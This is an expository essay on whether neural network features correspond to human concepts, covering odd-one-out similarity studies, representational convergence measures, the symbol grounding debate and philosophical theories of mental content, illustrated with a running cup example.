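In late 2026 some researchers made a stronger case for individual neurons, this time in language models. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire estimated that about 90 per cent of the neurons in one open model have a single main function. Anthropic's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* reported that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at the same time. Balsam also describes the layers containing these neurons as already fairly sparse and tractable, but expects researchers to need other tools for the rest of a language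 model.

These claims are compatible with most of what Freiesleben found. He argued against the idea that each concept is represented by a single unit, while Cammarata argued that each unit responds to only one concept. Both can be true of the same network. For example, it could have 37 units that all respond to aeroplanes and nothing else.

Cammarata's figure also depends on counting a neuron's positive and negative outputs separately, so a neuron that signals one thing when positive and something unrelated when negative can still pass. His estimate covers one model, and a neuron's main job need not correspond to any concept people have. Anthropic's result is compatible with a neuron contributing to one concept in one text and a different concept in another.

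### Choosing the odd one out

Another approach is to give people and networks the same task and work out which features would explain their answers. The most common task shows three objects, such as a cup, a bowl and a chair, and asks which is the odd one out. Researchers then give every object a score on a few dozen dimensions. The scores can't be negative, and most are close to zero. The similarity of two objects is the sum of the products of their scores:

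s(cup, bowl) = cup₁ × bowl₁ + cup₂ × bowl₂ + …

The more similar the cup and bowl are, compared with the other two pairs, the more likely the chair is to be the odd one out:

P(chair is odd) = exp(s(cup, bowl)) ÷ [exp(s(cup, bowl)) + exp(s(cup, chair)) + exp(s(bowl, chair))]

A computer adjusts the scores until they predict as many of the recorded choices as possible. Nobody specifies the dimensions in advance. People name each one afterwards by looking at the objects that score highest on it.

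An example with a white cup, a blue bowl and a white chair shows how a missing dimension would affect the choices.

| Object | Holds liquid | Furniture | White |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cup | 1.2 | 0 | 1 |
| Bowl | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Chair | 0 | 1.5 | 1 |

With all three dimensions, the chair is the odd one out 47 per cent of the time and the bowl 39 per cent. Without "white", the chair is the odd one out 62 per cent of the time and the bowl 19 per cent. Two systems that agree about liquids and furniture can therefore still make different choices if only one of them uses "white".

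In *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, Du, Fu and colleagues (2024) applied this method to 1,854 everyday objects. These form about 1.06 billion possible triplets, and the researchers used 4.7 million of them. The human answers came from an earlier study with more than 12,000 online volunteers. The language model GPT-3.5 received the objects' names and short descriptions, while Gemini Pro Vision 1.0, which accepts images, received the pictures.

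| | GPT-3.5 | Gemini Pro Vision | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own choices that 66 dimensions predict | 56.7% | 63.4% | 64.1% |
| Best possible, given inconsistent answers | 65.1% | 73.8% | 67.2% |
| Dimensions that are easy to interpret | 60 of 66 | 57 of 66 | 62 of 66 |
| Dimensions that match a human one | 31 of 66 | 42 of 66 | – |

The first row shows how well the dimensions describe each system's own behaviour, not how well they agree with people. Guessing would give 33.3 per cent. The last row does measure agreement with people, but by a lenient standard. Du and colleagues counted two dimensions as a match when their correlation was above 0.4, and at a correlation of 0.4 one dimension accounts for only 16 per cent of the variance in the other.

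Many of the shared dimensions concerned broad kinds such as animals, food and vehicles. The models also had some finer distinctions. Gemini, for example, had separate dimensions for containers and fluids, where people had one for things to do with fluids. But the models lacked the human dimensions for red, white and black. GPT-3.5 had no way of detecting that the cup in a particular photograph was red, because it received only a general description. Gemini received the photograph and still showed no dimension for red or black.

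None of these results locates a feature inside a model, because the dimensions come from the model's answers. Du and colleagues could compare answers with internal states in two models whose internal states are open to inspection. They correlated the models' similarities between 48 objects with people's.

| | Similarities from the model's answers | Similarities from its internal states |
|---|---|---|
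| Llama 3.1 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Qwen2-VL | 0.70 | 0.42 |

Qwen2-VL, which accepts images, gave answers that were much more human-like than its internal states. But those states came only from the part of the model that processes images, so its language component may explain the gap.

The choice of task can also affect the result. *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models* (2023) estimated the similarity between concepts in a language model in two ways, from the features the model attributed to them and from its odd-one-out choices. The feature-based estimate accounted for 89 per cent of the variance in people's direct similarity ratings, and the odd-one-out estimate for 69 per cent. A single task may therefore give an incomplete picture of a model's features.

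GPT-3.5 and the first Gemini are several generations old, so the lack of colour dimensions may not carry over to current models. Later studies have extended the comparison. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) used representations from a larger language model, LLaMA3-70B, to predict people's odd-one-out choices. Their accuracy fell below the ceiling of about 68 per cent that disagreements between people impose. *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in LLMs* (2025) collected about 35,000 judgments from each of 77 models to find out which design choices best predict a match with people. *Aligning MLLMs with the Latent Structure of Human Cognition* (2026) tells models to ignore the background and tests them with and without step-by-step reasoning. Both changes could affect whether colour dimensions appear,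 because a model that answers at once may judge by the kind of object alone.

### When an "animal" feature responds to cages

*Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans* (2024), by Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues, derives features from the hidden responses of VGG-16, a convolutional network trained to classify photographs. The researchers showed the network 24,102 pictures of the same 1,854 objects and recorded its responses just before the output. To measure how similar two pictures were, they multiplied the network's responses to them, unit by unit, and added up the products. In each set of three pictures, they counted the one outside the most similar pair as the odd one out. From 20 million such choices they derived 70 dimensions, compared with 68 for people.

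Two raters, who did not know which dimensions came from people, judged whether each one concerned appearance, meaning or both. Most human dimensions concerned meaning, such as being food. Far more of the network's dimensions concerned either appearance alone, such as being round or green, or both appearance and meaning. Four other networks showed the same tendency. It was weaker in CLIP, which had learned from images paired with text.

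Overall, the similarities between objects in VGG-16 correlated with people's at 0.55. Some individual dimensions matched better, with correlations of up to 0.80, but even good matches could be misleading. One of the network's dimensions looked like "animal" because its highest-scoring pictures showed animals, but it also had high scores for cages and mesh, and low scores for some animal pictures that scored highly on the matching human dimension.

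Mahner and colleagues had checked the network's dimensions in three ways before making this comparison. They mapped which regions of a picture affected a dimension, generated new images that gave it high scores, and altered the colour, shape or background of existing pictures. All three checks broadly supported the names people had given the dimensions. The researchers found the cages only when they looked for pictures on which people and the network disagreed. So a feature can appear to pass the coactivation test if researchers look mainly at its strongest examples.

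The three checks also changed the pictures rather than the network, so they do not settle the second test. Mahner and colleagues removed dimensions one at a time to see which mattered most for each choice, but they removed them from their statistical description of the choices, not from the network. They found that meaning mattered more in people's choices and appearance mattered more in VGG-16's.

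The difference may be partly due to the task. When people say which of three objects is the odd one out, they can draw on everything they know about cups and chairs. Mahner and colleagues acknowledge that people may rely more on appearance when they only have to recognise an object. VGG-16 learned only to name what was in a photograph, so its features may be more like the ones people use to recognise objects than the ones they use to compare them.

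### What language models know about using a cup

A model trained only on text has the opposite problem, because its training includes descriptions of cups but no experience of seeing or holding one. *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared models' ratings of about 4,442 words with human ratings from two existing collections. Seven of the rated properties did not refer directly to the senses or to movement, such as how pleasant or how large the thing is. Six concerned the senses, such as how much people experience it by taste. Five concerned movement, such as how much people experience it through hand and arm actions.

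People disagree about such ratings, so Xu and colleagues tested whether a model agreed with individual people at least as well as those people agreed with one another. The table shows the number of properties for which they found no evidence that the model did worse.

| Model | Not sensory or motor (of 7) | Sensory (of 6) | Motor (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4 | 7 | 4 | 2 |
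| PaLM | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini | 3 | 0 | 0 |

All four models did best on the properties in the first column. GPT-3.5 and PaLM had learned from text alone, while GPT-4 and Gemini had also learned from images, so Xu and colleagues tested whether image training helped most with properties related to vision. A property's connection with vision accounted for 70 per cent of the variance in how much the match with people improved from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, and 26 per cent from PaLM to Gemini.

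This supports a role for images, but learning from them can't be the whole explanation. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 differ in other ways too. On taste, GPT-3.5's agreement with people was 2.79 standard deviations below people's agreement with one another, while GPT-4's was only 0.05 below, even though photographs reveal little about taste and people's ratings for taste and vision are almost unrelated. Gemini, which also had images, fell short on all six sensory properties.

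GPT-4's results also show that a model doesn't need a body to learn which parts of the body people use. For actions of the hand and arm, which matter a lot for cups, GPT-4 agreed with individual people slightly better than they agreed with one another. But these ratings measure only what a model can report. A model might rate "cup" correctly for hand movements when asked, yet not use that information when it writes about someone drinking tea. Checking whether it does would require the second of Freiesleben's tests.

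### Do different networks arrive at the same features?

If there were one best set of features for describing the world, capable networks might all learn it, and people might have it too. In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed a version of this idea, the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. It holds that networks become more alike as they grow larger and more capable, even when some learn from images and others from text, because they all come closer to modelling the same reality (Landau and Keren, *The Concept of Representation in ML*, 2026).

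Researchers compare two networks by which things each treats as similar, because the networks may have different numbers of units and so can't be compared unit by unit. Suppose an image model receives photographs and a language model receives their captions. For each photograph, researchers find the ten other photographs closest to it in the image model and the ten captions closest to its caption in the language model. The neighbour score is the average proportion of photographs in the first list whose captions are in the second. It is high when the two models mostly agree on neighbours, for example by placing a cup near the same mugs and bowls.

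Another measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), compares the similarities between all pairs of items, not just near neighbours. Suppose the distances from a cup to a bowl, a stool and a chair are 1, 5 and 6 in one model, and 1, 1.1 and 1.2 in another. The cup has the same neighbours in the same order in both models, but only the first model separates containers sharply from seats. That difference can lower CKA without affecting the neighbour score.

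Gröger, Wen and Brbić found in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) that larger networks can look more alike for reasons unrelated to what they have learned. One reason is width, which is how many numbers a network uses to describe each item. If two networks describe each of *n* items with *d* random numbers, they have nothing in common, yet their CKA is roughly *d* ÷ (*n* + *d*). With 1,024 items, that is 0.11 for networks of width 128 and 0.50 for networks of width 1,024. Chance raises the neighbour score much less. For ten neighbours among 1,024 items, chance agreement is about 1 per cent whatever the width.

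Depth also inflates the scores. Researchers usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two networks with 12 and 24 layers have 288 pairs of layers to compare, while two with 32 and 40 have 1,280, so the deeper networks are more likely to get a high score by chance.

Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects by shuffling. They match each picture with a random caption, repeat the whole comparison, including the search for the best layers, and do this many times. This gives a threshold *t* that unrelated pairs would rarely exceed. The corrected score is

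corrected score = (observed score − t) ÷ (1 − t)

or zero if the observed score is below the threshold. Suppose a small pair of networks scores 0.30 with a threshold of 0.15, and a large pair scores 0.60 with a threshold of 0.50. The large pair's raw score is twice as high, but the corrected scores are 0.18 and 0.20.

Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models. It lowered the correlation between a language model's capability and its CKA with vision models from 0.86 to 0.45, but the correlation between capability and the neighbour score stayed near 0.85. They conclude that networks converge on which things are near each other, but not on the distances between them, and call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis.

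A correlation of 0.45 is still a trend, though a weaker one, and the correction is now in dispute. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) argue that correcting the best match over all layers can remove a trend, because the best match expected by chance rises with the number of dimensions a network effectively uses. For one family of language models, the correction changed the correlation between size and CKA from 0.68 to −0.85. When they compared fixed layers instead, either in the middle or at the end of the language models, the corrected trend kept its original direction. They conclude that whether networks converge on overall distances remains an open question.

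Another 2026 study, by Koepke and colleagues, found that the neighbour score falls sharply in larger collections if the number of neighbours stays the same, and concluded that networks share only coarse structure. Shi and colleagues attribute at least part of this drop to a change in what the score measures. In a collection of a hundred varied objects, a mug's ten nearest neighbours might include bowls and jugs. In a collection of a million, they might all be mugs, so two networks would get a high score only if they represented the same mugs as most alike. When Shi and colleagues increased the number of neighbours in proportion to the collection, the score stayed nearly stable in the models they tested.

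Two networks could have a perfect neighbour score and still not share people's features. If both placed cages among the animals, as VGG-16 did, they would agree with each other but differ from people. The captions in these comparisons make that less likely for the language models, since they learned from text that people wrote, but only a direct comparison with people can rule it out.

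## Does a learned category detector ground a word?

Suppose a network has a reliable detector for cups and prints the word "cup" whenever the detector responds. The word then has a connection to cups that a word in a printed dictionary lacks. Researchers disagree about whether this connection gives the word a meaning of its own or the word still means something only to its readers.

### Learning Chinese from a Chinese dictionary

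The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad (1990), in *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, compares a computer to someone trying to learn Chinese from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. Each entry explains one unfamiliar word with other unfamiliar words, so the search leads only to more marks on paper. Harnad considers this difficult but possible for someone who already speaks another language. Codebreakers have deciphered ancient scripts by drawing on their own language and what they knew of the world. He considers it impossible for someone with no first language, and says that even all the literature ever written in Chinese would not help. This claim bears on language models trained only on text.

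A program that works only with symbols is like the person with no first language, because the shape of the word "cup" has nothing to do with cups. The symbol grounding problem is the question of how the program's symbols could mean anything without an outside interpreter.

Harnad built on the philosopher John Searle's "Chinese room" argument of 1980. Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines sitting in a room and following English instructions for answering one string of Chinese characters with another. To people outside, the answers look like those of a Chinese speaker, but Searle understands none of them. A computer following the same instructions as a program would do nothing more than Searle does, so he concludes that running a program is not enough for understanding.

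### From images to names

Harnad's proposed solution starts with internal copies of the patterns that objects cast on the senses, which he calls iconic representations. A system can tell two cups apart and judge how alike they are by laying one copy over another and measuring the mismatch. But it can't yet identify them as cups, because the copies are too numerous and blend into one another. In the toy case at the start, the first picture of the cup overlapped more with a bowl than with the same cup further to the right.

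To identify things, the system needs a detector that keeps only the features that reliably distinguish members of a kind from other things the system might confuse them with. Harnad thinks people learn most of these detectors from experience, and he suggested that machines could learn them with neural networks. The system can then attach an arbitrary name, such as "horse", to whatever the detector picks out.

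Once a learning system has detectors for some names, it can learn other names from descriptions. If "horse" and "stripes" each have a detector, then "a zebra is a horse with stripes" lets someone who has never seen a zebra recognise one. A hidden unit like the earlier one for "both dark" can combine the two detectors.

| Picture | "Horse" detector | "Stripes" detector | "Zebra" unit |
|---|---|---|---|
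| Brown horse | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Striped mug | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Zebra | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Horse in a striped blanket | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The last row shows that joining two names does not give a full description, which would have to say that the stripes are on the animal's coat. For that, the system also needs a grammar that relates its names to one another.

Harnad does not think that an internal copy means anything by itself, any more than the image in a camera does. His test is whether the whole system can tell apart, identify and describe all the things its symbols refer to. If it can, he says, its symbols no longer depend on an interpreter for their meaning. He adds that even this would not guarantee meaning in the subjective sense.

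### Teaching a network a name by description

In *From Robotic Toil to Symbolic Theft*, Cangelosi, Greco and Harnad tested the last step with ten networks. Each network had 49 inputs for a picture, 6 for names and only 5 hidden units. The pictures showed circles, ellipses, squares and rectangles in eight sizes and eight positions.

The networks first learned to respond to each picture with the largest example of its shape, and then to add the shape's name. In the third stage they received no pictures and learned to pair "circle" and "square" with the new word "symmetric", and "ellipse" and "rectangle" with "asymmetric". ("Symmetric" here meant, in effect, as wide as it is tall.) Finally, the networks saw the pictures alone, to test whether they would call a circle "symmetric" even though they had never seen that word paired with a picture.

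Networks that had learned the four names gave the correct new name 92 per cent of the time. Control networks, which had learned the shapes but not the four names, got 63 per cent, where guessing would give 50. Cangelosi and colleagues call this effect grounding transfer. It can work because names and pictures pass through the same five hidden units. Circles and squares produce a similar response in those units, and that response comes to activate "symmetric".

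The networks had some help, because the description named a grouping they had already half formed. After the first stage, before they learned any names, their hidden responses to circles and squares were closer together (a distance of 0.82) than those to circles and ellipses (1.12). A description that cuts across such groupings might be much harder to learn from.

A second experiment used Harnad's example. The networks learned "horse", "turtle", "stripes" and "spots" from pictures, and then "zebra" from "horse" plus "stripes" and "sportoise" from "turtle" plus "spots". Eight of the ten networks named both new animals correctly at least half the time, and none of the controls did. Six controls named most of the zebras correctly but never got a sportoise right, so they may just have favoured the word "zebra".

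### Twenty numbers for each concept

CATS Net is a recent and much larger system in the same spirit. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A neural network for modeling human concept formation, understanding and communication*, gave it two parts. One part looks at a picture and answers yes or no. The other receives a concept vector, a list of 20 numbers that stands for a kind of object, and turns it into a set of gates between 0 and 1. Each gate multiplies the response of one unit in the first part:

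gated response = gate × response

Suppose a picture shows a mug on a chair, and the units for handles and backrests respond at 0.9 and 0.8. If the vector for "cup" sets their gates to 1 and 0, only the handle unit's response passes through, and the network outputs "yes" for a cup. The vector for "chair" could set the gates to 0 and 1, so that the same network checks the same picture for a chair instead.

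The vectors start as random numbers. Training adjusts the network's weights and the vectors in turn, holding one fixed while the other changes. Guo and colleagues trained 30 copies on the 1,000 kinds of object in ImageNet. On new pictures, accuracy for individual kinds ranged from 86 to 100 per cent, where guessing would give 50.

Learning the vectors improved accuracy only slightly. With fixed random vectors, accuracy was still 94.4 per cent, about two percentage points lower, so an arbitrary label does nearly as well for familiar kinds. Learning the vectors mattered more when the researchers cut each part of the network from three layers to one. Accuracy was then 79.3 per cent with fixed random vectors and 95.4 per cent with learned ones.

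The arrangement of the vectors matters when one network passes a concept to another. Guo and colleagues tested this kind of transfer on a smaller collection with 100 kinds of object, including cups, bowls and chairs. A "teacher" network learned all 100 kinds and a "student" learned 99. A third network learned to translate the teacher's vectors for the 99 shared kinds into the student's, and then translated the vector for the missing kind. Using only the translated vector, the student judged pictures of the missing kind with a mean accuracy of 72.9 per cent across 100 teacher-student pairs, each with a different kind held out.

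In another test, Guo and colleagues used vectors derived from ordinary language. They took the position of each of the 100 names in a word space like those Word2Vec produces and compressed it to 20 numbers. A network trained with 99 of these vectors then judged the remaining kind from its name alone, with a mean accuracy of 74.7 per cent.

These results show that 20 numbers can carry enough information for a student to pick out an unfamiliar kind much better than chance. But the kind was unfamiliar to only part of the student, because CATS Net takes features from ResNet50 as its visual input, and ResNet50 had already been trained on ImageNet's labelled photographs, which include cups and several sorts of chair. A student with no training on "chair" may therefore have started with features that were good for recognising chairs.

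CATS Net is weak evidence about how a system acquires features, because its gates select and weight features that another network learned from human labels. This is close to what psychologists called fixed-space learning. CATS Net is better evidence for Harnad's last step, in which a learner that already has suitable features learns a new category without seeing examples. Even there, the teacher passes on a code for setting gates rather than a description such as "a horse with stripes".

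An earlier version of the system suggests that some concepts are hard to learn this way. In *Emergence of Symbols in Neural Networks for Semantic Understanding and Communication*, Chen, Guo and Yu (2023) trained a network on 99 of 100 kinds, froze its weights and had it learn the remaining kind by adjusting only the 20 numbers. It did better than chance whichever kind was left out. For bees, flatfish, keyboards and worms, though, it did significantly worse than when the weights could also change. The vectors for these kinds tended to be far from those for the others, so what the network had learned from the other kinds was less useful. Harnad likewise held that a system must learn some of its names directly.

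Chen and colleagues claim that the system solves the symbol grounding problem and answers Searle, because understanding a symbol just means being able to set up a network to perform the functions to which the symbol refers. By defining understanding this way, they assume that the symbol refers to something, which is the point in dispute. They acknowledge that people had defined the categories. They expect that a system could form its own by acting and receiving rewards, but they did not test this.

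### If a machine finds the features itself

The computer scientist Yutaka Matsuo argues that the grounding problem should disappear once machines learn their own features. In a Japanese conference paper, *AIの未解決問題とDeep Learning* ("Unsolved problems of AI and deep learning"), Matsuo (2014) says that the problem arises only because programmers supply the machine's symbols. If the machine first works out from data what is worth representing, and a name comes afterwards, the symbol never exists apart from what it stands for.

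Sugomori makes a similar argument in *Java Deep Learning Essentials*, using the example of a cat. Someone who doesn't know the word "cat" sees a cat in the street, then sees another and recognises it as the same sort of thing. When somebody later says "That is called a cat", the person connects the word to a concept they already have. Sugomori infers that a machine could understand the word if it could find the feature by itself and understand the concept from that feature.

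The argument is right that a name that arrives after the detector can inherit the detector's connection to cats. But it also assumes that the machine can "understand the concept from the feature", and finding a feature does not guarantee that. The dimension of VGG-16 that looked like "animal" also had high scores for cages. If someone had named it "animal", the word would have been connected from the start to a detector for something other than animals. Locatello and colleagues also proved that pictures alone do not determine which features a machine will find, so people may not have a word for the machine's own grouping.

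Matsuo's later statements are more cautious. In *Will AI surpass human intelligence?* (2016), he still traces the old problem to the difficulty of extracting features. For example, he says computers could not understand that a zebra is a horse with stripes. But he lists symbol grounding as the fifth of six future steps, after machines have learned from images, other senses, movement and interacting with things. In an article on deep learning and cognitive science, Matsuo (2021) names embodiment and symbol grounding as two essential problems that researchers were still trying to solve.

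### Help from the trainer

In *Solving the Symbol Grounding Problem*, the philosophers Taddeo and Floridi reviewed fifteen years of proposals and concluded that none had succeeded. Their "zero semantical commitment condition" requires a system to develop the meanings of its symbols from scratch. Nobody may build meanings in beforehand or supply them from outside. The system may have sensors, motors and learning procedures, as long as these do not already contain meanings.

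Taddeo and Floridi argue that a network trained on labelled pictures fails to ground its words, because the person who chose the labels already knew what they meant. They make this objection to Harnad's proposal and to the networks of Cangelosi and colleagues, which learned the names of shapes by being given the correct answers. The same objection applies to CATS Net, which was trained on yes-or-no answers.

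Taking away the labels does not satisfy them either, because the network still needs a built-in bias towards one grouping of the pictures over another, and a person has to check afterwards whether the groups make sense. They also reject CLARION, a system by Ron Sun that learns from rewards, because the programmer decides its goals and what counts as success. Artificial evolution has the same fault in their view, since the programmer writes the formula that determines which systems survive.

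The condition is useful for showing where human knowledge enters an experiment, but it is hard to say exactly what it forbids. It clearly rules out labels such as "cup". Convolutional networks, however, are built to respond to a pattern in the same way wherever it appears in an image. This bias contains no information about any particular kind of thing, so it could count as one of the learning procedures that Taddeo and Floridi allow.

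The condition would also exclude too much if we applied it to people. Children learn "cup" from adults who already know the word, and evolution has given them biases such as treating objects as separate things. Few people would conclude that a child's word means nothing. The condition makes more sense as a demand on explanations of how meaning first arose, when there was nobody to supply it. Taddeo and Floridi object that the work on Harnad's model does not explain how the first organisms gave meaning to what they sensed. They later proposed their own solution, based on an agent's actions, but it drew the objection that it did not meet their condition either.

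### A camera in the Chinese room

Searle's objection would still apply even if nobody had supplied any labels. He considered the suggestion that a computer could understand if it were inside a robot with a camera and motors. He replied by imagining himself inside the robot in place of the computer. Some of the Chinese characters he receives now come from the camera, and some of those he sends out move the robot's arms, but he doesn't know this. He follows the rules as before and still understands nothing, so he concludes that the camera has only given him more symbols.

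Harnad agrees that plugging a camera into a symbol system would not be enough to ground its symbols. In his proposal, what the system does with the name "horse" depends on the detector and on the internal copies of what the senses received, so the symbols do not form a separate system. The copies, unlike words, do not have arbitrary shapes.

The cup sorter would sort as well as before if we replaced "cup" with "blick" throughout. But replacing every level of brightness with a random code number would make its trained weights useless, because they rely on similar numbers standing for similar amounts of light. So the camera's output, unlike the word "cup", is not just a set of arbitrary symbols.

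But this doesn't fully answer Searle, since he could do the sorter's arithmetic with pencil and paper. Harnad notes that if a symbolic simulation of a neural network can do everything the network can, then such networks are just a special kind of symbolic model. Searle could not, however, use pencil and paper to turn light into the first set of numbers. So Harnad's answer works only if we count the sensors as part of the thing that understands, and ask whether the whole robot understands instead of the person inside it.

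Searle has a further reason for saying no. He holds that aboutness is a biological phenomenon, as dependent on the chemistry of its origins as photosynthesis or the production of milk. If so, no experiment with robots could solve the problem. Steels (2008), in *The symbol grounding problem has been solved, so what's next?*, replies that many things depend on how a system is organised rather than on what it is made of, as when the euro replaced the franc and the lira and the new material still worked as money. He adds that even photosynthesis can take place in many different materials. His reply shows that Searle's comparison does not prove his point, but it does not show that aboutness depends on organisation rather than material.

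### Robots that make up their own colour words

Steels calls a symbol grounded if the system has a method for deciding which objects it applies to. By that standard, the robot Shakey had grounded symbols in the early 1970s. It could obey a command to go to the next room and approach the big pyramid in the corner. But its programmers had worked out in advance how it should recognise pyramids and big objects. Steels therefore thinks the real question is whether a robot can learn to connect symbols to objects by itself.

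Steels does not think labelled examples achieve this, and he expects they never will. A person still chooses the examples and takes the words from an existing human language. He therefore agrees with Taddeo and Floridi about a network trained to name cups.

Steels's own solution is a guessing game between two robots at a table with colour samples. The speaker picks a sample, finds a colour category that separates it from the others, and says the category's name. The hearer looks up its own category for that name and points to the sample that fits. The game succeeds if the hearer points to the sample the speaker picked. Which distinctions matter depends on the samples. A broad category is enough to tell a red sample from a blue and a green one, but the robot needs a finer category if there are two reds. Steels counts the problem as solved if the robots become more successful as they play.

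People designed the game, gave the robots a shared goal and decided what counts as success, as Sun did for CLARION, so Taddeo and Floridi's objection to CLARION would apply here too. Still, the robots depend less on people than the cup network does, because nobody specifies where red ends and orange begins.

Success in the game also covers only part of Harnad's proposal. The robots can connect a name with a colour, but Harnad also wanted names that combine to describe new things. In *Solutions and Open Challenges for the Symbol Grounding Problem*, Cangelosi thinks the most research is needed on how to get from linking names to things to linking names to one another.

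Much of the dispute over whether the problem is solved comes from applying these different standards to the same case, such as a network trained on labelled pictures of cups.

| | What "grounded" requires | Does the cup network qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| Harnad | Detectors for the things named, in a system that can also combine names into descriptions | In part: it has the detector |
| Steels | Concepts and words that the system forms for its own tasks | No: people chose the examples and words |
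| Taddeo and Floridi | Meanings developed from scratch | No: the labels came with meanings |
| Searle | Aboutness of the kind that brains produce | No: it only runs a program |

Even on Harnad's account, the most favourable to the network, a detector does not determine what its name refers to. He borrows an example from Saul Kripke in which people first give the name "gold" to a shiny yellow material that is really fool's gold. Their detector works perfectly on every sample they have. They later need new features to tell fool's gold from real gold, but Harnad says "gold" would still be the right word for what they had been trying to pick out all along. If he is right, something other than the original detector made the word about gold.

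## What would make a learned state be about cups?

Philosophers have several theories of what else could make a learned state be about cups, and we can test them all on one example. Suppose a robot with a camera serves tea. When its internal state C becomes active, the robot pours tea into the thing in front of it, hooks a finger through the handle and lifts. It learned this by trial and error. A sensor in its arm reported whether it had lifted a full vessel, and the training procedure strengthened the connections that had led to successful lifts.

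C responds directly to a certain pattern of light at the camera. Cups usually produce this pattern, but some bowls also produce it in dim light, and a technician could project it into the lens. Suppose C has been active 100 times since training ended.

| What was there | Times C was active | If C means "cup" | If C means "cup or dimly lit bowl" | If C means "the pattern is here" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
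| Cup | 90 | Correct | Correct | Correct |
| Bowl in dim light | 8 | Wrong | Correct | Correct |
| Projector, no vessel | 2 | Wrong | Wrong | Correct |
| Total errors | | 10 | 2 | 0 |

The robot's wiring and behaviour are the same whichever column is right. A theory of content has to identify the right column and explain why it is right. Most of the theories below are also designed to do this without mentioning meaning, belief or intention, because those are the things to be explained.

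### Why causes alone are not enough

Causal theories say that a state is about the things that cause it. They build on an objection to the old idea that a state represents whatever it resembles. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* attributes the objection to the philosopher Dennis Stampe. A photograph of Judy looks just as much like her identical twin Trudy, but it is a photograph of Judy because she was in front of the camera.

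But bowls sometimes cause C too. If C is about everything that causes it, its content is at least "cup or dimly lit bowl", and the robot made no mistake about the eight bowls. Fodor (1984), in *Semantics, Wisconsin Style*, traces this disjunction problem to the assumption in causal theories that a state represents whatever it correlates with best. C correlates better with "cup or dimly lit bowl" than with "cup", so whatever seemed to cause an error becomes part of C's content.

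The pattern of light is an even better match, since it was there all 100 times. This is the distance problem. A chain of causes runs from the cup through the light and the sensor to C, and a causal theory must explain why C is about the cup rather than a later link. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) illustrates the problem with a chair. Someone who sees a chair across the room represents a solid object over there. If they represented only the light in their eyes, they would not try to walk over and sit down.

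A causal theorist could count only causes that operate under normal conditions, and say that dim light is not normal. But the pattern reaches the camera under normal conditions too. It also isn't clear why C should still mean "cup" in dim light, rather than "cup or bowl".

Fodor adds that we know which conditions are normal for a device such as a thermometer because we know what the device is for. A coin in someone's pocket also changes width with the temperature of the air and of the person's body. But the coin isn't for measuring temperature, so we have no reason to say that its width indicates one of these temperatures and that the other interferes.

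### Dretske's learning period

Dretske's first solution was to let learning fix the content. Dretske (1983), in *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, starts from a strict definition of information. A signal *r* carries the information that *s* is F if

P(s is F | r, k) = 1

where *k* is what the receiver already knows, and *k* alone would give a lower probability. Dretske insists on 1 because information would otherwise leak away along a chain of signals. If each of two links is 91 per cent reliable, the whole chain may be only 0.91 × 0.91, or about 83 per cent, reliable.

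Information in this sense cannot be false. Since training ended, the probability of a cup given C has been only 0.9, so C does not now carry the information that a cup is there. But if training took place in good light, with no projector, the probability was 1 during training, and C developed to carry that information. Dretske identifies a state's content with the information it developed to carry, so when a dimly lit bowl later activates C, C still means "cup" and is false. His example is a child who has learned what birds are and then calls an aeroplane a bird.

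Dretske does not explain how the child learns to recognise birds. As far as he is concerned, it is "a miracle". His theory requires learning to produce a state that responds to the right information, but he does not say which internal features make this possible.

Training examples always carry more than one piece of information. A child who learns to recognise water also receives information about oxygen, since all water contains it. Dretske argues that the child's concept is about whatever properties the child has become sensitive to, and that we can identify those properties by testing. The child does not call rust water, although rust also contains oxygen, so the concept is not about oxygen.

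Fodor uses this kind of test against Dretske. If a dimly lit bowl had appeared during training, it would have activated C, just as it does after training. So training linked C to "cup or dimly lit bowl", and the later response to a bowl is correct. Dretske cannot ignore what would have happened, because he says elsewhere that someone who learned "water" from one liquid, but would have responded in the same way to another, has a concept that applies to either liquid.

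Fodor also objects that there is no clear moment at which a learner finishes learning a symbol. He adds that if errors were possible only after a learning period, information that an animal is born with could never be false.

Dretske could reply that a teacher would have corrected the response to the bowl. Fodor rejects this because it makes C's content depend on what the teacher intended, and an intention is itself about something. But the robot would not have needed a teacher. Its finger would have found no handle, the sensor would have registered a failure, and training would have weakened the response. Engineers chose that signal, but nobody intends the correction an animal gets when it burns its mouth. However, this reply works only by changing the theory so that content depends on which responses succeed, not only on what C correlates with.

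### A function to indicate cups

Dretske later gave a larger role to what a state does. In Stich's summary of the 1988 version, a state first merely indicates some condition. Conditioning then makes the state cause a movement *because* it indicates that condition, and this gives the state the function of indicating the condition. On this view, C is about cups because training gave it control of the arm for indicating cups. Philosophers call such theories teleosemantic because they derive content from a function that a state or its users got from selection, learning or design. Functions leave room for error because a thing can fail to perform its function, as a damaged heart fails to pump blood.

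Dretske recognised that the distance problem returns here. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes his example of ocean bacteria that need oxygen-free water. Tiny magnets inside them point them towards magnetic north, and so down into the sediment. If someone holds a bar magnet nearby, they swim up and die. The magnets made a mistake if their function is to indicate oxygen-free water, but they worked perfectly if it is to indicate the local magnetic field. Natural selection favoured indicating oxygen-free water by means of the magnetic field, just as the robot's training favoured detecting cups by means of the pattern.

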